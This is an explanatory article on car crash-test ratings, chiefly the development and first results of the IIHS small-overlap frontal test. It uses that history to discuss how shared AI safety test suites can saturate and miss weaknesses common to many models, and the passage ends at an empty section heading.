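# Standardized crash tests, the small-overlap test, and what they teach about shared AI safety tests

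## What crash-test ratings measure, and what a shared AI safety test is

A crash-test rating is a published grade for how well a new car protects the people inside it when it hits a barrier under fixed conditions. Those conditions, which engineers call the test configuration, are the speed, the barrier, the point of impact and the dummies in the seats. The US government began frontal tests in 1979, and other organisations have since set up their own. Buyers use the grades to compare cars, and manufacturers redesign cars to earn better ones. In 2012 a new test that struck only the outer quarter of a car's front revealed a weakness that most models shared and no earlier rating had measured.

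Safety tests for artificial intelligence now follow a similar plan. Models from many developers answer the same fixed set of questions, and each model gets a score. A shared test is useful because it lets people compare products. But if every developer designs to it, every product may have the same flaws that the test misses. Crash testing has a long enough record to show how large both effects have been for cars, and that record is a starting point for studying them in AI.

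### Legal minimums and consumer ratings

Crash-test ratings supplement legal safety requirements. In the United States, every car must meet the minimum set by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. In the European Union, authorities must check a car against the standards before anyone may market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*.

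A consumer rating programme crash-tests new cars and publishes grades, but it cannot ban a car from sale. This is true even of the US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which is run by a regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) calls it "a consumer information program, not a compliance program". The physical test used for ratings can be much the same as the one required by law. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2006) set 35 mph as the top speed for the legal frontal barrier test with a belted dummy the size of a small woman, and NCAP's frontal test is also run at 35 mph. But a car either meets the legal standard or fails it, and a manufacturer gains nothing by exceeding it. NCAP gives between one and five stars, so a car that already satisfies the law can still win or lose customers because of its rating.

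Taxpayers fund NCAP. For model year 2025, NHTSA picked 37 vehicles to test, which together with older results for unchanged models gave ratings for about 87% of the new fleet. Insurers, which pay out when people get hurt, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit. According to IIHS's *Membership*, more than 100 companies contribute, each in proportion to the premiums it collects. The institute began rating cars in 1995 "to fill gaps in government testing" (IIHS 2025), and it buys most of its test cars from dealers as any customer would.

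Europe's main programme, Euro NCAP, spreads the cost among its member organisations. Each sponsors at least one test a year, usually of a model that matters in its own market, and manufacturers can also ask for tests of their own models. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* says that around 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, and stresses that the procedure is the same whoever sponsors the test. Manufacturers have the test protocols in advance, so their engineers can design for a better grade years before the car exists, and can see exactly where extra strength would not improve it.

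### One frontal test, from run-up to grade

In the IIHS moderate-overlap test, a car runs at 40 mph into a barrier with an aluminium honeycomb face that crushes on impact. The overlap, which is the share of the car's width that strikes the barrier, is 40%, on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the forces resemble those of an offset collision between two cars of equal weight, each travelling at just under 40 mph. A Hybrid III dummy the size of an average man sits at the wheel, and since 2022 a smaller dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, has sat behind it. Technicians dab greasepaint on the driver dummy's head, knees and lower legs before the crash so that smears will show what it hit.

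Sensors in the driver dummy record 32 measures, including head acceleration, neck forces, chest compression and the loads on each leg. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation 2.0 Rating Guidelines* (2024) group these into four body regions and grade each measure good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A region takes the grade of its worst measure, so a good neck reading cannot make up for a bad head reading.

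The main measure for the head is the head injury criterion, which engineers compute from the head's acceleration over 15 milliseconds. A score up to 560 is rated good, up to 700 acceptable, up to 840 marginal, and anything higher poor. The US airbag rule allows a maximum of 700, so a car whose dummy registers 690 meets that legal limit but is rated only acceptable, well short of good.

Besides taking readings from the dummy, engineers measure intrusion, which is how far the crash has pushed structure into the space where people sit. They record the position of seven points before and after the crash: two on the lower instrument panel in front of the dummy's knees, four in the footwell and one on the brake pedal. They also check how much the front door opening has shortened. These measurements are needed because a dummy has only one size and one posture. A collapsing panel may miss its knees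 by a few centimetres but hit those of a taller driver, and IIHS treats major intrusion as a good predictor of injury even when the dummy's sensors register little.

High-speed film records the dummy's movement, which is the third kind of evidence. Every car starts with zero demerits and gets three if the steering column shifts by 100 mm or more and ten if a door opens.

The overall grade depends on the total number of points a car receives for less-than-good results. An acceptable chest result adds 2 points, a marginal result for the driver's legs and feet adds 4, and a poor result for the head and neck adds 20. Good results add nothing, and neither does anything the test doesn't measure. A total of 0 to 5 makes the car good, 6 to 10 acceptable, 11 to 24 marginal, and more than 24 poor. A car with an acceptable result for the driver's chest, a marginal one for the legs, and good results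 everywhere else totals 6 points and misses the top grade by one. The weights reflect a judgement about which injuries matter most. Even a poor result for the driver's legs adds only 6 points, so a car with that single fault is still rated acceptable.

### Why full-width and offset tests find different faults

In the government's frontal test, the full width of the car hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph. Two belted dummies sit in front, one the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman beside it. NHTSA's stars show the chance of a serious injury, meaning one that puts a person in hospital. A chance below 10% earns five stars, and a chance above 40% earns one.

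IIHS presents its offset test and the full-width test as complements, because each is harder on different parts of the car. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the same car carries about 31% more of it in the offset test, at 40 mph, than in the full-width test, at 35 mph. Less than half of the front has to absorb that energy in an offset crash, so the side that is hit folds further back towards the driver. In the full-width test, the entire front shares the load, so the structure crumples less and the car stops more abruptly, which puts more demand on the belts and airbags.

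Neither allows every comparison a buyer might want to make, because the test itself limits which results are comparable. A heavier car hits a fixed barrier with more energy, so its test is more severe. NHTSA warns against comparing frontal ratings between cars of different classes or cars more than 250 pounds apart.

### The frame rails and the unprotected corners

Both tests load the frame rails, two lengthwise beams behind the bumper of a modern car. The rails support the engine, and in a frontal crash they absorb much of the energy by crumpling in a controlled way. The longer they take to crumple, the more gently the passenger compartment slows down and the better it keeps its shape. A full-width barrier strikes both rails, while a barrier that covers 40% of the front strikes one.

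The rails are set in from the sides of the car. *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013), the paper behind the IIHS test of that name, estimates that about 20% of the car's width on each side has no energy-absorbing structure in front. IIHS says the main crush structures are in the middle 50% of the front end, which leaves 25% on each side. By either estimate, a tree or an oncoming car that hits only the corner can pass outside the rail.

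The crash that follows is mechanically different. The force goes straight into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between engine and cabin). It often drives the wheel back into the driver's footwell. The car also slides sideways, away from the obstacle, so the driver moves both forward and towards the door. The bending structure can push the steering wheel and its airbag towards the middle of the car, and the driver's head may then slip into the gap between the airbag and the door.

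Stronger rails do little in these crashes, because the force never passes along them. Either the passenger compartment has to hold its shape without them, or the crush structure has to extend further outward. When IIHS took up the problem, no federal standard or consumer test covered such crashes.

| | US NCAP frontal test | IIHS moderate-overlap test | IIHS small-overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|
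| Speed | 35 mph | 40 mph | 40 mph |
| Barrier | Rigid | Deformable | Rigid |
| Share of width struck | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Frame rails in the path | Both | One | Neither, or barely |
| Evidence for the grade | Dummy sensors | Dummy sensors, intrusion, dummy movement | Dummy sensors, intrusion, dummy movement |

### What an AI safety test suite is

An AI safety test suite is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a grading method for comparing how safely different AI models behave. A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. The makers of a suite usually start with a list of hazard categories, such as fraud, self-harm or dangerous medical advice, and write prompts for each. They run every model on the same prompts. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, marks each response by a written rule, and the makers publish the share that passed.

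For example, a test item in the category of unsafe food advice might have a prompt in which a user says that a pot of cooked rice sat on the kitchen counter all night but smells fine, and asks whether it can go into a child's lunchbox. The rule counts a response as safe if it advises throwing the rice away and unsafe if it approves the lunch. This is because bacteria in warm rice can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. If a suite has 1,000 such items and a model passes 970, its score is 97%.

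The prompt corresponds to the crash test's barrier, and the grader to its sensors and cut-offs. The grader's rule also reflects a judgement, as do the points for legs and heads. For example, a model that refuses to discuss food at all never approves the lunch, but whether it passes depends on how the test's makers chose to score refusals.

The item is also one configuration among very many. The same cook might ask in Swahili, ask about pasta, or bring up the rice at the end of a long conversation about saving money. A score on the original wording is direct evidence only about that wording, and testers have to find out by experiment how far it applies to the others. Crash engineers have good grounds in mechanics for expecting a frame rail that works at 40 mph to work at 38, though even in cars the inference held only as long as the force took the same path. Nobody has a comparably strong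 theory of how a model's behaviour carries over from one phrasing to another.

### Saturation and common weakness

A test becomes saturated when products improve until nearly all of them get the top grade and the test no longer tells them apart. When IIHS began its moderate-overlap tests, most vehicles were rated marginal or poor. IIHS says every vehicle now earns a good rating in the original version. A saturated test may still serve as a floor, since a manufacturer that let its structure weaken would stand out at once. But it gives buyers no reason to choose one car over another and manufacturers no reason to improve further. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test partly for this reason. An AI test suite on which every leading model scores 99% has the same problem.

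Saturation can also hide a common weakness, a flaw shared by many products that lets one kind of event defeat them all. A buyer who learns of a flaw in one manufacturer's product can buy from another, but switching does not help if every product has the same flaw. Comparing the products will not reveal the flaw either, because none of them lacks it. The exposure could be greater for AI models than for cars, because crashes happen to one car at a time, whereas a person who finds a wording that defeats many models can post it for anyone to copy.

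A common test does not necessarily cause a common weakness. Front wheels need room to turn, which by itself pushes the rails inward, and car corners may have been weak long before anyone graded a crash. In that case, the tests only failed to reveal an old flaw. The more troubling possibility is that they helped keep it in place by drawing money and engineering effort to the part of the car that earned grades. IIHS says that manufacturers "design vehicles with our tests in mind" and gives this as the reason cars got safer. The same habit could explain why the corners were neglected. Adding a test for the flaw would be enough if the existing tests only missed it, but if they also steered effort away from it, each new fixed test could leave another gap in the same way.

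## Investigations of real crashes that revealed the untested weakness

Almost 90% of the 2007 models that IIHS tested earned its top frontal grade, up from about a quarter of the 2000 models. Yet Bean, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Fatalities in Frontal Crashes Despite Seat Belts and Air Bags*, estimate that 4,835 Americans died in frontal crashes in 2007 while wearing seat belts in seats with airbags. Belts and airbags together cut the risk of death in a frontal crash by about 61%, so thousands of deaths would remain even if every car worked as intended. National death records contain little information about why a particular crash was fatal, so researchers had to go through the wrecks one at a time to find out whether the remaining deaths had a pattern.

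### How investigators read a wreck

The American reviews all draw on the Crashworthiness Data System, a national sample of police-reported crashes that NHTSA has investigated in detail since 1979. A case file holds photographs, measurements of damage and intrusion, and a list of the occupant's injuries and the places inside the car that the occupant struck. Some also have readings from the car's event data recorder.

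A short code sums up the damage. In 12FLEE6, for instance, 12 means that the force came from straight ahead, at twelve o'clock. F stands for the front of the car and L for its left side. The last E means that the damage was at a corner and no more than 16 inches wide, and 6 indicates how deep it went.

That code belongs to a 2004 Dodge Neon that collided with a 1997 Ford Escort of nearly the same weight, left corner to left corner. Neither car's frame rails touched anything. The Neon's airbags fired, but the crash pushed the steering wheel 13 inches into the cabin, and the driver, who was 60 and weighed 300 pounds, died of chest injuries. Bean and colleagues matched those injuries to the steering wheel and the door panel, and attributed the intrusion to the crash missing the frame rails. The Escort's driver, who was 29, survived with leg injuries. Age and weight may well have made a difference,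 but we can't tell how much by measuring the wreck.

The NHTSA team counted a factor as primary if the occupant would probably have lived without it, and as secondary if it only added to the risk or followed from something earlier. For a missed frame rail, the reviewers asked whether a crash at the same speed would have carried a low risk of death if the rail had taken the load. One reviewer summarised each case, and the whole team, which included engineers, crash investigators and a statistician, then debated it until they agreed. They stress that the results are their own judgements and that no formula would reproduce them. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations On-Site Small Overlap/Oblique Impact Investigation* (2018) likewise calls crash investigation "an inexact science".

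The severity of corner crashes is especially easy to misjudge. Researchers usually measure severity by how much a car's speed changes during the impact, but a car that hits an obstacle with its corner often glances off and keeps much of its speed. *Frontal impacts with small partial overlap* (1998), which drew on recorders installed in about 100,000 vehicles, describes severe crashes of this type as having a fairly low change of speed but major intrusion. The software that estimates speed change from crush damage added to the problem. According to a study that Bean and colleagues cite, its estimates were 29% too low when the overlap was under half. For the Neon, it estimated a change of 15 mph, on a road with a posted speed of 55.

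### What the case reviews found

Lindquist, Hall and Björnstig (2004) looked for this problem in Sweden. The standard damage code appeared to exaggerate how often a car's frontal structure took part in a crash, because it records where something touched the car, not which beams carried the load. Lindquist therefore developed a way to trace the load paths, the parts through which the force travelled. The researchers applied it to 53 frontal crashes that killed 61 people between October 2000 and September 2001, in an area with 40% of Sweden's population.

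American papers usually cite this work for the finding that 34% of fatal frontal crashes were small-overlap. Lindquist's thesis, *Fatal car crash configurations and injury panorama*, attributes 48% of deaths among belted occupants to small-overlap crashes, more than to any other configuration. The two percentages may have different denominators, though Bean and colleagues also describe the 34% as a share of belted deaths. With 61 deaths in total, chance could move either figure by about 12 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the deaths came in crashes comparable to the barrier tests then in use.

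Some of the Swedish cars may have been weak everywhere. Brumbelow and Zuby (2009), at IIHS, avoided this problem by studying only cars rated good in the moderate-overlap test. They used American case files for 2000 to 2006 and included every belted driver or front passenger who died or was seriously injured, except people whose only serious injuries were to the arms or legs. There were 116 such people, and all but one of their cars also had four or five government stars. Zuby (2009) reports in *Full Frontal Crashes* that 24% of the cases were small overlaps, 24% were moderate overlaps and 19% were impacts of the car's centre with something narrow, such as a tree. In 14 cases, the car went under a larger vehicle. Only 6% were full-width crashes like the government's test, and nobody died in those.

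The two configurations that American rating programmes tested thus accounted for about 30% of the cases. As cars get better at surviving the tested crashes, untested ones, such as those at the corners, make up a larger share of the remaining harm even if they have become no more dangerous. Zuby reads the 6% this way, as a sign that the government's programme had worked.

NHTSA's own review looked only at deaths. The team began with 139 belted drivers and front passengers who died in frontal crashes through 2007 in vehicles of model year 2000 or later. It dropped 17, for instance because the person turned out to be unbelted or a rollover had caused the death, and sorted the other 122 by the main reason the crash was fatal.

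| Main reason for the death | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Crash extremely severe or freakish | 49 |
| Corner or oblique impact | 29 |
| Car went under the rear or side of a heavy vehicle | 17 |
| Occupant unusually vulnerable, mostly through age | 15 |
| Centred impact with a tree or pole | 4 |
| Other | 8 |

In corner impacts, underrides and pole crashes, the other object largely misses the structure meant to absorb the energy. Bean and colleagues call this poor structural engagement, and it accounts for 50 of the 73 deaths left after excluding the extreme crashes. In full-width and offset crashes with good engagement, the kinds that were tested, the team found no deaths unless the crash was severe or the victim frail.

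The 29 corner and oblique deaths also come to 24% of the total, but the match with the IIHS figure is a coincidence. Only 16 of the 29 died in corner impacts. The other 13 died in oblique impacts, in which the force came at an angle and the rails tended to bend aside instead of crumpling.

In *Characteristics of Small Overlap Crashes*, Sherwood, Nolan and Zuby (2009) studied how injuries occurred in 21 crashes in which most of the load fell outside the left frame rail and the driver had a serious injury to something other than an arm or leg. In these crashes, a car hit a fixed object such as a tree, two cars met head-on along parallel lines, or two cars met at a slight angle. Intrusion was the main cause of injury, and the further the structure came in, the worse the injuries were. IIHS researchers re-examined these cases for *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation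 Test* and found that 80% of the head injuries they could document came from contact with something on the outer side, such as the windscreen pillar, the other vehicle or a tree. Lindquist's thesis had described the same outward movement, with the upper body thrown into the door and pillar.

The three American reviews are not independent, because they sample the same database over overlapping years and Zuby is an author of two of them. The Swedish study is separate evidence, and so is FIMCAR (2011), a European research project on frontal crashes. In British case files, FIMCAR found problems with how the colliding structures met in 40% of fatal cases. Low overlap was one of the two main problems of this kind in car-to-car crashes.

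### Injuries that stronger corners would not prevent

Among the 116 people in the IIHS study, about as many were injured without substantial intrusion into the cabin as with it. Some of those injured without it struck the interior because the belt and airbag did not stop them in time, and others were injured by the belt itself. Their crashes involved multiple impacts more than twice as often as the crashes with substantial intrusion. A first impact can throw a person out of position or set off the airbag before the collision in which it is needed.

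In all but two of the centre impacts, the structure kept intrusion low, and almost half of the vehicles had hit something else before the tree or pole. IIHS had already crashed good-rated cars into a 10-inch pole for research, but the injury risks the dummies recorded did not match the chest and abdominal injuries of real people. Zuby concludes that the dummies and the chest criteria may need revision. A new barrier would have done little about this, because the problem was partly in how injury was measured.

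Other crashes were too severe for any plausible design to withstand, such as one in the IIHS sample in which a car went off an open drawbridge. In the moderate-overlap crashes with heavy intrusion, the cars were travelling much faster than the test speed, so an identical test at 40 mph could not have exposed the problem. Small overlaps stood out because they made up 43% of the crashes with heavy intrusion, which a structural test can help reduce.

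### Disagreement over the size of the problem

The strongest challenge to the 24% figure came from research that a carmakers' association paid for. In *The Incidence and Severity of Small Overlap Frontal Crashes in NASS-CDS*, Prasad, Dalmotas and German studied 746 belted drivers who were killed or seriously injured in frontal crashes in vehicles of model year 2000 or later. They compared photographs of the wrecks with cars that IIHS had crashed in its new small-overlap test. Only 31 were a good match and another 26 a moderate one, so the test represented about 4% to 8% of the cases. The researchers think the true share is nearer 4%. Restricting the analysis to cars with a good moderate-overlap rating hardly changed the result.

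Much of the gap arises because the two studies counted different crashes. Brumbelow and Zuby included any crash in which the main load passed outside the rails, however violent, whereas Prasad and colleagues included only those with damage that resembled the test's. The carmakers' study also used the standard damage code, which Lindquist had distrusted, to choose which photographs to review, so its reviewers would never have seen a corner crash miscoded as a full-width one. The study's funding is a reason for caution, but its lower figure is probably the better guide to how many crashes the IIHS test reproduces. Brumbelow and Zuby's higher figure is better evidence of how often the rails played no part.

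Prasad and colleagues report that researchers for German insurers classed 485 of 1,930 frontal collisions, about a quarter, as small-overlap. The researchers judged that such crashes mattered little for deaths but a great deal for leg injuries. The 116 IIHS cases could not have shown the full extent of those injuries, because the IIHS left out people whose only serious injuries were to the limbs.

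None of these percentages is an estimate of lives saved. NHTSA's team applied its sample to the national count and estimated that corner, oblique and narrow-object crashes that were not exceedingly severe killed about 1,100 people in 2007. To save all of them, every car on the road would have needed corners that absorbed energy as well as a frame rail does. A new test might bring about a small or large part of that improvement, and only the later records of redesigned cars could show how much.

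Case reviews also cover people who were killed or hurt but leave out those who were unhurt in similar crashes. AI incident reports have the same gap. A crash type may appear in many case files because it is deadly or merely because it is common. Prasad and colleagues could check this because their database included uninjured people. Among drivers whose cars had damage confined to the left third of the front, 2.0% died or had serious injuries, compared with 1.6% of those whose cars had damage across the full width. The difference is modest, but the left-third group includes many crashes milder than the ones IIHS had in mind.

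### The delay between harm and a public test

Volvo had found the weakness long before. The company had run similar small-overlap tests since the late 1980s, according to Claims Journal (2012), an insurance trade publication. *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap* (Planath, Norin and Nilsson, 1993) describes the crash analysis behind Volvo's test and a car designed to pass it. In the Swedish crashes analyzed, severe partial overlaps were 3% of frontal collisions but caused 14% of the moderate or worse injuries. According to a 2013 paper with the same main title, the early tests used 20 to 40% overlap against a rigid barrier, at up to 65 km/h (40 mph).

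Volvo's figures appeared two years before IIHS rated its first car, so the moderate-overlap test cannot have created the weak corner, though it may have helped the weakness persist. Prasad and colleagues suggest that Volvo's method attracted little notice perhaps because regulators and rating programmes were adopting the 40% deformable barrier instead. Volvo's engineers had warned against designing cars only for the severe partial-overlap test.

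The first IIHS small-overlap ratings came out in August 2012, nineteen years after the 1993 paper. They also came about twelve years after the oldest cars in the American reviews, which covered model years 2000 onwards and reported their findings in 2009. Part of that delay is hard to avoid, because new cars have to sell, crash and turn up in the sample before anyone can study them. NHTSA's team needed all the cases through 2007 to get somewhat more than 100 deaths in recent models. Waiting for more cases would have made the cars older, and some were already old, since a vehicle sold as a 2000 model could have a design from 1995 or earlier.

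## Laboratory crashes: building the small-overlap test and the first results

IIHS had learned from the case reviews which crashes its ratings missed, but to rate cars it needed a single crash that it could repeat on every one. Corner crashes vary in angle, in how much of the car's front is involved and in what the car hits, so IIHS had to find out whether one barrier could represent them all.

### How a corner crash unfolds

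In the crashes that IIHS staged to develop its test, the obstacle passed outside the frame rail, and most rails deformed by less than 5 cm. The obstacle instead hit the front wheel and drove it back into the hinge pillar (the post that carries the front door's hinges), the footwell and the sill below the door. Above the wheel, the obstacle usually pushed back a lighter beam, the upper rail, along with the housing at the top of the suspension. Most of these parts are right next to the driver's space, so little material can crush before the cabin starts to give way.

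The cars also slid away from the obstacle, which sent the dummy towards the door. Overhead film of a Ford Fusion crash shows the car shifting sideways for the first 120 milliseconds with almost no rotation. The steering wheel meanwhile moved towards the middle of the car, by more than 10 cm in seven of the 16 crashes. In the worst cases, the dummy's head missed the airbag and went into the gap beside it, where the car's structure was pushed in furthest.

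A 1,600 kg car at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, carries about 256 kilojoules of kinetic energy (½ × 1,600 × 17.9²), as much as it would gain in a fall of 16 metres. If the car stops dead, the crash has to absorb all of that energy, but a car that glances off the barrier keeps some. If it leaves at 20 mph, it keeps a quarter of its energy, 64 kJ, and the crash absorbs the other 192 kJ. If it leaves at 30 mph, it keeps 144 kJ and the crash absorbs 112 kJ. Without the frame rails to absorb it, the passenger compartment and the parts around it have to manage most of the crash energy, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

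The shape of the obstacle therefore makes a large difference, since a car can slide off a barrier with much of its speed if the edge is well rounded but not if it is sharp.

### Choosing a barrier

For *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test*, Sherwood and colleagues at IIHS ran the 16 crashes with three midsize cars: the Ford Fusion, the Mitsubishi Galant and the Volvo S60. All the cars travelled at 40 mph with a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel. The crashes covered six configurations, two with another car and four with a fixed barrier. They did not run the Volvo in the 15-degree crash or the pole crash.

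| Configuration | Overlap | Sideways movement of the car | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical car, head-on | 22% | Medium | Low |
| Another car, at 15 degrees | Hard to define | Greatest | High |
| Flat rigid barrier, 50 mm corner radius | 20% | Small | Highest |
| Flat rigid barrier, 150 mm corner radius | 25% | Medium | High |
| Rigid pole, 250 mm radius | 25% | Medium | Medium |
| Deformable barrier | 20% | Small | Low |

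The researchers chose the flat barrier with a corner radius of 150 mm. It moved the cars sideways about as far as the head-on crash between identical cars did, whereas the barrier with the 50 mm corner and the deformable barrier moved them too little. The pole moved them the right distance sideways, but that crash was too mild to test the passenger compartment. The 150 mm radius is also close to that of many roadside trees and posts, and the flat face makes the barrier wide enough to catch the wheel, as happens in most real corner crashes.

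The chosen barrier is a compromise that copies no single real crash. It pushed more structure into the cabin than the head-on crash between identical cars did, and it moved the car sideways less than the 15-degree crash did. The 15-degree crashes were also the hardest on the dummy, with ten readings at or above 80% of the injury reference value, including the only high chest readings.

Volvo's engineers also settled on a radius of 150 mm. Jakobsson, Kling and colleagues, in *Severe Partial Overlap Crashes*, simulated 378 collisions between two cars, varying the angle, the sideways offset and the speeds. Intrusion was greatest at an angle of 15 degrees and an offset of 1.2 metres. They then crashed real cars into barriers of different radii. A barrier with a radius below 150 mm did plenty of damage but didn't throw the dummy towards the door as real crashes do, and a car that hit one with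 a 250 mm radius glanced off with too little damage. At 150 mm, the car's forward and sideways changes in speed were close to those in a collision between two cars at 12 degrees.

This agreement is some evidence, because Volvo used its own cars and a different dummy. But Volvo had published a corner test in 1993 and had an interest in seeing it confirmed, and Volvo's paper came out after IIHS had announced its choice.

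### Whether one crash can stand for many

The Volvo S60 did best of the three cars in all four configurations that IIHS tested. It had the least intrusion and no high dummy readings, and its airbag caught the dummy's head most reliably. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that design features that work in one small-overlap test should also help across the range of real corner crashes. If luck alone had determined the rankings, the same car would have come first in all four configurations about one time in 27, so the Volvo's lead very likely reflects a real difference in design.

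The ranking is weaker evidence for the general conclusion. The S60 was not tested in the 15-degree crash, which was the most severe for the dummy. The Fusion and the Galant did not rank consistently against each other. Their intrusion was similar in the footwell and at the dashboard, the Fusion's sill bent inwards much further, and the steering wheel results were mixed. The configurations consistently distinguished a far stronger car from the others, but they did not reliably separate two cars that were close in strength.

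A larger gap is that the study did not show how a car strengthened for this one barrier would do in other crashes. The S60's maker had studied many kinds of corner crashes for years, so it is no surprise that the car held up against several obstacles. IIHS could not have tested a car designed around the new test, because no manufacturer had yet had time to build one. The study showed that the test could identify a car with broad protection, but not whether it would lead other manufacturers to build such cars.

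### From wreck to grade

The first results followed IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012). Engineers grade six components, and each grade below good adds points.

| Points added by each component | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure; restraints and dummy movement; thigh and hip | 2 | 6 | 10 |
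| Leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 makes the car good, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor.

The structure grade comes from measurements of intrusion at ten points, some low around the driver's feet and some higher around the dashboard and steering column. Engineers grade the low group and the high group separately, and the worse of the two determines the structure grade. A car with a poor reading at even one point in a group can't score better than marginal for that group. Engineers can also lower the grade by one level for damage that the ten points don't capture, such as a footwell that traps the dummy's feet.

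Engineers grade restraints and dummy movement using a separate set of demerits, which they assign mainly from high-speed film. A car gets one demerit if the front airbag gives the head some help but the head slides off it, and two if the head largely misses the airbag. A side curtain airbag that doesn't deploy also adds two. The steering wheel adds one demerit if it moves sideways more than 10 cm and another if it moves more than 15 cm. A car with no more than one demerit gets a good grade, and a car with six or more gets a poor one. If a door opens, the grade is automatically poor.

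Under these weights, a car can fail even when the dummy's sensors register no danger. A poor rating for structure alone adds 10 points, which makes the car marginal overall. If the restraints are also rated poor, the total is 20 and the car is rated poor, whatever the readings for the head, chest and legs. As in the moderate-overlap test, structure counts separately because a collapsing cabin may hit a real driver even if it missed the dummy.

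Component grades that Automotive World published for 11 minicars in January 2014 show how points add up to an overall rating. The Chevrolet Spark had a marginal structure (6 points), acceptable restraints (2) and good results for every part of the dummy, so its total of 8 made it acceptable. The Ford Fiesta was rated marginal with 19 points, from a marginal structure, poor restraints, and acceptable results for the head and legs. The Mitsubishi Mirage had the same grades for structure and restraints, but a good head result and a poor leg result brought its total to 20, which made it poor.

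### The first results

IIHS began with midsize luxury and near-luxury cars because these usually get new safety features first, according to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*. It published ratings for 11 of them on 14 August 2012. It rated the Acura TL and Volvo S60 good and the Infiniti G acceptable. The Acura TSX, BMW 3 series, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were rated marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Lexus ES 350 and Audi A4 were rated poor.

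The results varied widely. According to Claims Journal, the Volvo's cabin looked much as it did after a moderate-overlap test, with a few inches of intrusion, while the Lexus IS had up to ten times as much. The Lexus's windscreen pillar bent, its footwell collapsed, and the intruding structure trapped the dummy's left foot. The Volkswagen's driver's door came off its hinges, which IIHS had never seen in a test. In seven of the 11 cars, at least one of the side airbags protecting the driver failed to deploy. Engineers had designed these airbags mainly for side impacts.

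In December, IIHS published grades for 18 midsize family cars, which did better than most of the luxury models (The Auto Channel, *IIHS-Family Cars Outperform Luxury Models In Rigorous New IIHS Crash Test*, 2012). Grades for 13 small SUVs followed in May 2013. Only the Subaru Forester was rated good (Consumer Reports, *2014 Subaru Forester is the first small SUV to ace tough new*, 2013), and five were rated poor (Cicchino, *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, 2013). None of the minicars was rated good. Of another 12 small cars, only the Mini Cooper Countryman was rated good (IIHS, *Status Report*, 2014).

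| Group and date | Cars | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midsize luxury, August 2012 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Midsize family, December 2012 | 18 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Small SUVs, May 2013 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Minicars, January 2014 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Small cars, July 2014 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 6 | 19 | 19 | 21 |

IIHS later described the early results as about 10% good and 40% poor. The five groups in the table total 9% good and 32% poor. These figures exclude 12 small cars from August 2013. Half of those scored badly, according to Claims Journal's *Half of Small Cars Score Badly on Tougher U.S. Crash Tests* (2013), but counting all six as poor would raise the poor share only to 35%. IIHS may have counted a different set of cars. On either count, far more cars were poor than good, at a time when nearly all new cars did well in the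 other frontal tests.

The minicars had the worst results, and their low weight does not obviously explain them. A lighter car has less energy to absorb when it hits a fixed barrier. At 40 mph, a 1,100 kg car carries about 176 kJ, compared with 256 kJ for the 1,600 kg car. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chevy Spark only subcompact car to pass insurance group crash test* (2014), Joe Nolan of IIHS says that small, light vehicles have an "inherent safety disadvantage". That disadvantage applies in collisions with heavier vehicles, so it comes on top of whatever these grades measured.

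The weakness was common, but three of the first 11 cars did reasonably well before public ratings gave any credit for a strong corner. Results could differ even within one company, as Acura's TL was rated good and its TSX marginal. A buyer in 2012 could therefore have avoided the worst performers by choosing a different car, but no published rating showed which one until August of that year.

### Good readings in collapsing cars

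All 11 cars in the first group had good results for the head, neck and chest. If IIHS had graded them only on those readings, it would have found nothing wrong with any of them. The pattern continued in later groups. All 11 minicars had good chest results and ten had good head results, but none had a structure rated better than marginal, and five had structures rated poor.

These readings don't match real crashes, in which people in similarly damaged cars often have serious upper-body injuries. IIHS suggested several reasons. People move around more than a dummy does and are often out of position when the crash begins. In several tests, the dummy's head narrowly missed the intruding structure, which a person's head might have hit. The dummy also measures sideways forces poorly because engineers designed it for frontal crashes. In the Lincoln MKZ, the dummy's head missed the front airbag completely,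 but its readings were still good. In a 2014 test of a Fiat 500L, the dummy's head slid off the airbag and struck the windscreen pillar, but the sensors recorded only a mild impact.

Switching to a different dummy was not an easy solution. Sherwood and colleagues cite paired small-overlap tests in which THOR, a newer and more lifelike dummy, moved the same way as the standard one. But when Volvo's engineers used a THOR with a modified shoulder, its head moved towards the windscreen pillar and door, as in real crashes.

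The dummy registered danger only to the legs. The tibia index measures the combined bending and compression of the shin, and a value above 1.20 is poor. IIHS recorded 2.05 for the left leg in the Lexus IS and 0.45 in the Volvo S60. But leg injuries are rarely fatal, and a poor leg result adds only 4 points. The low grades in 2012 therefore came mostly from tape measurements and film. They depended on the judgement, which the case reviews support, that a collapsing cabin injures people even when it misses the dummy.

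### Whether Volvo's own testing explains its result

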